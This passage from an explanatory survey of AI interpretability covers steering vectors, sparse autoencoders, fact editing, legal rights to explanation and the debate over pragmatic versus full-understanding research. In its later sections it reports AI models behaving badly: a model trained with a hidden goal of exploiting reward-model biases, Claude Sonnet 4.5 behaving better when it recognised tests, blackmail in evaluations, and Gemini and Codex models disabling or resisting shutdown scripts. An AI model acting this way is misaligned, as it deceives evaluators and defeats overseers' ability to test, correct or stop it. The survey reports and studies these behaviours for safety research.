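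Something similar may have happened in the bird study by Bogani and colleagues. When the model was right, people who saw its label and concepts were correct 90% of the time, compared with 74% for people without support. Since the model was wrong about exactly two items in ten, accuracy on those items works out from the overall figures to roughly 50% for people with the label and concepts and 69% for people without support. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, and the study found no significant differences for the items the model got wrong. Concepts seemed to protect people from the model's errors on the emails, but we can't assume that concept explanations do so in general.

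*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of clinical research, found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in unreliable ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reports that three of eleven studies linked clinicians' reliance on AI to problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. Some researchers now measure appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measures this in a study of ten sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus.

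### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn something from an explanation and then apply it without the model. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts that AlphaZero had learned but humans had not. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead along many possible lines of play.

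The researchers wanted vectors in the network's activations that could account for AlphaZero's plans. For each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point in a worse line. The method finds the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

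The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step up to $T$. For a concept that the plan avoids, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, keeps most entries at zero. A working version also needs a minimum margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every constraint. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require people to supply examples of a known concept. To look for concepts that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

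They then tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that fitted the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Control students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

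To select for novelty, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than patterns from human games did. That removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passes this filter fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human ones, but some grandmasters could still know it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to.

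In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

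| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper prints the last change as 6%, but 6 of 16 is 37.5% and 7 of 15 is 46.7%.) Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

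The larger problem is that the study describes no comparison group for the grandmasters, although the student networks had a control that showed what they could learn from random positions. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier, or because the first set had taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that top players are harder to influence in the second way because they already look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

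A useful control would give other grandmasters equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games, chosen without the concept vectors. If they improved as much as the original group, AlphaZero's moves would explain the improvement, and the search through its activations would have added little. The grandmasters in the study saw positions that a vector had selected, but not the vector itself or a description of the concept, so they had to find the common idea themselves. Even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what some of the positions have in common.

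Still, an explanation that only sounds convincing is more likely to get a high rating than to pass this test. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they also had to find the moves in puzzles they hadn't seen.

### A legal right to an explanation

People who are refused a loan or a contract have no such puzzles for testing what a company tells them. European law gives some of them a right to an explanation, which must be both faithful and useful.

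A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A plausible account of how credit assessments usually work would therefore not be enough.

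The Court also ruled that the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the customer can challenge the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, even if accurate. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

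The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to the contrastive explanation that Miller describes, and someone can test it by rerunning the model with other data. But even a true explanation of this kind can mislead by leaving out other factors. For example, if either an extra 200 euros of monthly income or a different postcode would have changed the result, the company might prefer to mention only the income.

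Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that they believe harms them. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including some used for hiring and credit, even if a person makes the final decision. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

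Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date seems unchanged. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk also appear to be postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

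Neither right lets customers run the model. They see one decision and one explanation, so they can judge whether the explanation is clear but usually not whether it is true. An authority or court with access to the system could change the income or the postcode and check whether the result changes as the company claims.

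## Prediction and control of behaviour

An authority that reruns a credit model with a higher income as input learns how the change affects the result, even if nobody there can follow the model's arithmetic. That may be enough for someone who wants only predictive control.

Being able to predict a model's behaviour does not always mean being able to change it, or the reverse. For example, a developer may be able to predict that a language model will refuse a request, because a probe detects harmful intent in its activations, but have no way to change the answer. A developer may also have a vector that makes answers more cheerful on average but be unable to predict which answers will change.

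Prediction and control aren't entirely separate, because to change behaviour in an intended way, the developer has to forecast what the model will do after an intervention. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how the model will respond.

### Computing a steering vector

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The commonest way to find the vector is to collect pairs of examples that differ in the concept, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences:

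$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\big), \qquad h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two examples in pair $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A negative $\lambda$ steers the other way.

Suppose a layer has two units, and someone runs three pairs of film reviews through the model. Each pair contains a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same film.

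| Pair | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

The average difference, (3, 2), is the steering vector. Suppose also that the later layers score "good" higher than "bad" by $h_1 + h_2 - 6$ points. A new review with activations (2, 2) gets −2 points, so the model writes "bad". Adding half the steering vector ($\lambda = 0.5$) changes the activations to (3.5, 3), which gives 0.5 points, so the model writes "good".

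The weights don't change, and a few examples may be enough. In a real model, however, the later layers aren't a simple sum, and a large $\lambda$ can spoil the text.

### Steering that works only on average

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined how steering affects individual inputs. They tested two language models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour of AI assistants, such as whether a model flatters its user. They computed a vector for each behaviour, added it to the activations at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the model's preference, in points, for the answer that showed the behaviour. Steerability is the slope of a line through these results, with preference plotted against strength. In the film review example it is 5, because each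 full step along (3, 2) adds 5 points.

Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. On several of the 40 sets, it was negative for almost half of the questions, so on those questions the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to encourage. An average can hide this, because if 60 questions gain 2 points and 40 lose 1, the average gain is still 0.8.

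Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had randomised whether the target answer was "A" or "B", but the models were often easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and which letter depended on the behaviour. Changes to the prompt also tended to weaken the effect of steering. Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people most want to use steering for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

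In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used the same kind of data to study 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. The differences in the table of film reviews point in similar directions, with cosine similarities to their average of 0.94, 0.92 and 1. The differences (7, −2), (−1, 6) and (3, 2) have the same average, but the first two have similarities of only 0.65 and 0.41, so the steering vector summarises those pairs less well.

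Steering was also more reliable when the activations of positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction. This qualifies the contrast between reading and control, because a behaviour that is easy to read along a vector tends to be easier to steer with it. Braun suggests that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That would explain both warning signs, though the evidence is correlational.

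Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector matches the model's own direction for the behaviour.

### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the plausible assumption that a wrong fact in a language model should be corrected by changing the weights where the model stores it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly.

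Each fact was located by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of a sentence, then copies activations from an undisturbed run back into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and noise on the subject cut this to 0.1%. If copying the activations at certain layers raised the probability to 46.2%, it would have restored half of what the noise removed.

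The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to make GPT-J give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried this at nine layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability each edit achieved. If locating a fact showed where to edit it, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

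Facts with larger tracing effects were not easier to edit. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, they were slightly harder to edit (the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

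ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

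Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. Causal tracing would then still show where information is during normal use, but not necessarily where an intervention works best. The study used short English statements of fact and two models no larger than GPT-J, so the result may not hold for other knowledge or for current systems. It does undermine a common way of checking explanations. Researchers often edit a component and take a change in behaviour as confirmation that the component stores something, but here such edits succeeded in layers where tracing found little.

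### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can simply prompt it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering to prompting and to fine-tuning, which trains the model further on suitable examples.

They took 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of SAE features and tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model wrote most of the examples for each concept, and the supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept. The detection test included difficult cases in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense.

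In the steering test, the models had to follow ordinary instructions while a method introduced the concept. A language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the instruction gets 0, and scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. For each concept and method, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

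| Method | Detection (guessing gives 0.5, perfect is 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
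| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but was the worst in this table at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples likewise greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

A good probe can make a poor steering vector. Suppose one unit stores sentiment plus topic, $s + t$, and a second stores topic alone, $t$. A probe can recover the sentiment exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding (0.5, −0.5) raises the probe's reading by 1, but it also lowers $t$ by 0.5, so the later layers receive a different topic. Adding (1, 0) changes only the sentiment. If favourable and unfavourable reviews cover the same topics, the difference in means lies along (1, 0). This may partly explain why the difference in means steered better than the probe, although its score was still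 low.

Prompting had an advantage in this comparison because developers train such models to follow instructions, and mentioning a concept is an easy instruction to follow. It also benefited more from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 to about 1.07. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to prompting in one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but fell far behind in the larger model. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because their concepts came from automatic descriptions, which often focus on particular words. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the SAEs' poor scores.

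Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up this last point. They labelled the features of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. For each of 11 sites, they kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still worked better.

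One of the filters favoured features with a measurable effect on the model's output. Leaving it out made little difference, so features that matched a tag well usually influenced the output in the expected way. This result is more favourable to SAEs than AxBench's, and it suggests that bad labels had made SAEs seem less capable than they are.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also starts with whatever the SAE represents well, whereas a developer usually starts with a behaviour that needs changing and may find no feature for it. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and think it is better suited to research,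 where it can help confirm what a feature represents, than to production.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Detecting a concept is useful even without steering, for example to monitor a system for harmful requests. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should need fewer examples than an ordinary probe and work better on unfamiliar inputs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines. For each task they selected the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a classifier on those. They compared these classifiers with logistic regression and four other standard methods applied directly to the activations.

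With plenty of data, a practitioner who tried every available method and kept whichever did best on validation examples would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average result on new examples. It brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as sentences in another language, they often did worse.

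Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in a more practical setting. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it had expected a classifier made of interpretable features to be more robust, but that this turned out to be largely false. It regrets having spent much of 2024 judging SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the study with 113 tasks, also warns that this measure may be a poor guide to practical value.

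Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that these tests used SAEs for the wrong task. In detection and steering, the user names the concept in advance, and SAEs compete with methods designed for that concept. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation also can't contain more information than the original, so a probe on the original has an advantage. SAEs should be more useful when the user doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, someone who wants to know which headlines attract readers can search thousands of features for those that predict clicks and find that "surprise" is one of them. The user may already be familiar with the concept without knowing that it predicts clicks.

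The DeepMind team largely agrees, but still considers SAEs powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Even a feature that appears in only one training run may suggest a good hypothesis, which anyone can check on new headlines. But that hypothesis is about headlines and readers, so confirming it would reveal little about how the language model works.

SAEs may not be better than simpler tools even at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also used them to search datasets for previously unknown problems, specifically misleading correlations and faulty labels. The SAEs seemed promising until the researchers got similar results with simple methods. Claims about discovery therefore need to be tested against simple methods, just as claims about detection do.

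### Finding a planted goal

Auditors who examine a model before its release don't always know what problem to look for, so an audit is a natural way to test whether unknown problems can be discovered. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden motive to exploit the biases of reward models, the same kind of motive that natural language autoencoders later helped auditors find. Four teams who knew nothing about the motive or the training then investigated the model.

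Three of the four teams identified the hidden goal. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included using SAEs, searching the data and trying to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not identify the goal.

This tests understanding more directly than steering does, because the teams had to identify a specific fact about the model that other people already knew. But the teams could combine several sources of evidence, so their success doesn't show how much the model's activations contributed. Semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs. The researchers had also planted the goal by training the model on documents that described it, and a goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents to find.

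The teams discovered the model's goal without having to explain how its layers produced the behaviour. That may be enough for an auditor. A description of the goal is still an explanation of the model, and it can be used to predict behaviour, for example that the model will put chocolate in its recipes.

### Reducing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The second case involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic was about to release. According to Google DeepMind, the model's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests was 0%. This result was not reliable, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a steering vector for test awareness from the activations, the measured misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

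Prompting and fine-tuning had no obvious advantage here. Developers could try to write tests indistinguishable from real use, but that is hard and likely to get harder as models improve. Yet the most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it. The DeepMind team takes this as evidence that even a very incomplete understanding can be useful.

The edit clearly changed the test results. The usual interpretation is that the model misbehaved more because it no longer recognised the tests, but side effects of the edit could also explain the change. The vector may also have captured another difference between the two prompts, such as caution or attention to ethical rules, or changing the activations may have impaired the model's judgment more generally. Either could raise the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 8% without changing whether the model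 believed it was in a test. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

Some checks would help show whether lost test awareness causes the rise in misbehaviour. If random vectors of the same length don't cause a similar rise, general damage becomes a less likely cause, though a vector that reduces caution along with test awareness would also pass this check. A stronger check is to apply the vector in situations that the model already takes for real. If misbehaviour rises there too, lost test awareness can't be the reason. Researchers could also make the tests more realistic without changing the activations, and see whether the same kinds of misbehaviour appear.

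The 8% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The edit only partly removed the model's test awareness, so what remained may have kept the figure too low, while the edit's side effects may have made it too high. If side effects account for the whole rise, the original 0% could have been right. A developer deciding whether to release the model therefore needs to know what the vector represents, and can't determine this from the change in behaviour alone.

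## Whether one aim should govern the others

The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic's researchers some control over the model without a confirmed explanation. There are other cases where faithfulness, usefulness and predictive control do not occur together.

| Case | Faithful? | Useful to a person? | Gives predictive control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list of the network's weights | Yes | No, because nobody can take it in | Only by running the network |
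| A reassuring reason that someone made up | No | People may accept it, but it can mislead them | No |
| A steering vector that works, though nobody knows why | It makes no claim about the model | As a tool, not as an explanation | Yes |
| A property that a probe can read but the network doesn't use | Not as a reason for the output | No | No |

A research team with limited time can't pursue every aim equally. People who want to make future AI systems safe have argued most actively about which aim should come first.

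### Measuring progress by tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up its earlier goal of reverse-engineering networks completely, which would mean working out every step of their computation. Its argument for a more pragmatic approach has roughly four premises:

1. The work should help ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, turns out well.
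2. It should pay off within about ten years, and preferably sooner, because AGI might arrive in two to five.
3. Researchers easily fool themselves, and internal measures such as an SAE's reconstruction error don't show whether they are getting closer to their goal.
4. Current models already show some of the behaviour that would be dangerous in more capable ones, so researchers can practise on them.

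The team concludes that every project needs a proxy task that gives objective feedback and stands in for a goal nobody can study directly yet. The argument doesn't depend entirely on the first premise, because the team thinks even researchers who only want scientific understanding should test their ideas on objective tasks.

A proxy task can test understanding, as when auditors had to discover a model's planted goal, or it can be a single prediction. In one of the team's own studies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before the work was done. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

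When the researchers read the model's written reasoning, the problem seemed to be two instructions that it couldn't both follow, although its behaviour had looked like self-protection. If that was right, a clearer prompt should solve the problem. They told Gemini that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and it then always complied.

The explanation led to a prediction that could have failed, and nobody had to look at the model's activations. But it was an explanation of Gemini. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The DeepMind researchers couldn't examine those models, so they could only guess why.

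### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, defended the more ambitious goal in the same month. His argument also has four main premises:

1. Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, so observers may not be able to tell an honest model from one that is scheming against them.
2. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that carries over.
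3. People who know why a safety method works can better judge when it will stop working.
4. Researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without an exact definition of it.

Gao compares the third premise to repairing software by changing settings until the error disappears. The programmer may have fixed the fault but doesn't know what might bring it back. The Gemini study partly supports Gao, since a clearer prompt solved the problem in one model but not in all the others.

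For the fourth premise, Gao proposes strict tests of explanations. One is causal scrubbing, which his team's own circuits don't yet pass. Another replaces a feature's real activations with the ones that its description predicts, and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. One way to score this is

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{described}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

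where $L$ is the model's error with the feature switched off, with the activations that the description predicts, or with the original ones. If the errors are 3.4, 3.1 and 3.0, the description recovers 0.3 of the 0.4 points that were lost, a score of 0.75. This is harder to pass than the usual test of feature descriptions, because a description that is slightly too broad will feed wrong values to the later layers.

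According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress. But a test on which they all score zero can't show which method is better, so for now researchers have to rely on weaker tests for feedback.

Gao sees rapid improvement on those. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model completes sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. Gao admits the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be simple while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

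### Whether anyone can understand a whole network

The Google DeepMind team doubts that researchers can come close to fully understanding a network. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by overlapping them, sometimes across several layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate these features, but they still leave substantial errors, and larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. Modern systems also produce long chains of text and use other software, so a single answer can depend on thousands of runs of the network.

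Self-repair causes a further difficulty. Suppose a component contributes 5 points to the right answer. When researchers disable it, other components contribute 4 points more than before, so the score drops by only 1. The experiment then makes the component look unimportant, although it contributed five times that much in the undisturbed network.

The team broadly thinks that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It suspects that interpretability has succeeded so far by studying the clear part. It still wants ambitious work to continue, as one bet among several.

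One critic told Gao that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can keep all of it in mind. Understanding only the part relevant to a given question doesn't avoid the problem, since someone would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If Gao would settle for a good argument instead of a complete one, the critic saw little reason to call his programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.

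Potts (2025) is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. These properties make experiments easier to run, but they don't necessarily make the results easier to understand. Anyone with the weights already knows every elementary step of the computation, and the remaining work is to find a shorter description that is still true. Researchers don't yet know whether one exists for the messy part of a network.

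### When success on a task misleads

Gao's tests at least measure understanding directly. A proxy task measures something else, and under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it ought to lie. If 95 of the 100 lies in a test contain such a statement, the detector catches 95% of them, but it would never catch a model that lies strategically without saying so.

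The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could diverge from the real goal. A commentator objected in 2026 that this is good practice but not a solution, because it gives researchers no way to recognise when the two have diverged.

In the work on Sonnet 4.5, for example, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it more likely to use blackmail. So a vector could suppress talk of tests and still leave open how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been worse, because that would favour vectors that themselves cause misbehaviour. For this reason, the DeepMind team recommends tuning vectors only to suppress test awareness, not to change the misbehaviour rate.

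Joshi and colleagues doubt that success on a proxy task will carry over to new cases unless there is a causal reason why it should. They also cite edits to a model's facts that fail when someone rephrases the sentence. They think a theory of identifiability could predict such failures. For instance, if sentiment and topic always changed together in the training examples, researchers should expect a "sentiment" vector to change the topic as well.

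Joshi and colleagues don't demand the same precision for every task. Suppose a method finds two features, $u = s + t$ and $w = s - t$, where $s$ is sentiment and $t$ is topic. A classifier can still recover the sentiment exactly, as $(u + w)/2$, so it doesn't need $s$ and $t$ as separate features. But someone who tries to edit only the text's sentiment by raising $u$ by 2 and leaving $w$ alone raises both $s$ and $t$ by 1, so the editor does need them separated. This brings Joshi and colleagues closer to the pragmatists than their criticism suggests, since the task determines how much of the network's structure has to be identified.

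### Judging research by the decisions it enables

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging research by whether it leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. For example, a developer might change the training data, or a doctor might ignore a prediction. The paper rates work on how concretely it describes the action and how well it tests the action's benefits. The claim "This could inform safety research" would rate low on both. The study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters rates high on both, although it had no comparison group.

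This standard is broader than the DeepMind team's, because it counts better performance and better help for users as well as safety. It is also demanding, because a method for changing a model has to beat prompting and fine-tuning and leave unrelated abilities intact, and an explanation for users has to improve their decisions. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

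The computer scientist David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove practical. A commenter on the DeepMind team's essay made a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts that exploratory work has value and gives examples that later led to practical methods. The DeepMind team concedes that this argument may be right, but still expects researchers to do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it.

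The paper also claims that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects how the model behaves. This is only sometimes true, because a decision can turn out well even if the explanation behind it was wrong. One of the paper's examples of success is a family of editing methods based on the idea that certain layers store facts, but one of these methods, ROME, also worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact being edited.

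### Purposes that may not require an explanation

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2019 that interpretability is often not what people need. She finds the word too vague to guide anyone, and points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. Treating the lack of an explanation as the problem can distract them from other ways to achieve those goals.

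Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's model treats two groups of applicants equally. If the model approves 800 of 1,000 reliable borrowers in one group and 600 of 1,000 in the other, the regulator has found a disparity without explaining the model. The Gemini study also fits Krishnan's view, because the researchers needed to correct one kind of behaviour and did so without examining the network.

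Her argument is weaker when nobody knows what to test for. Researchers could read the pneumonia system's rule about asthma, but measuring the system's accuracy on the hospital's own records wouldn't have exposed it. They might also have found the pattern by searching the records for groups with suspiciously low death rates, but only if they had thought to look.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a related view of medicine. He considers a model's opacity a problem insofar as it may prevent the model from working for new patients or keep clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. Making the model explainable is one of several responses, and another is to establish that it is reliable.

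Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson hold that what counts as an explanation depends on its audience and purpose. In their 2022 account, which they call explanatory pragmatism, explaining a model to someone means giving that person information from which they can draw the conclusions they need. A revised version, announced in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, describes explanation as something people do in a particular situation with a goal in mind.

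Explanatory pragmatism doesn't make every convincing story a good explanation. A rejected loan applicant who is given an invented reason may leave satisfied, but will draw false conclusions about what to change or whether to appeal. The invented reason serves the bank's purpose but defeats the applicant's. Pragmatists can therefore call it a bad explanation if the applicant's purpose is the one that counts, but pragmatism alone doesn't settle whose purpose should count.

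### Explanations of the model itself

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the model instead of the audience. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They require its explanations to meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network, not the software around it.
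- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the process from input to output without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible result would show that it is wrong.

They argue that a network that works well on new data must have picked up regularities, so its computation already contains an explanation of its behaviour. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the outputs isn't enough, so the false explanation of the program that uses $n(n+1)/2$ would not count as faithful.

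The definition deliberately separates mechanistic interpretability from concept-based work. A probe for stripes, for example, wouldn't qualify because it doesn't trace the process through to the output. The account of Gemini's confusion wouldn't qualify either, because it was based on text the model wrote. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that such work is useless, and they accept that explanations of the network alone may explain little about systems that use tools or contain several models. Companies increasingly deploy such systems.

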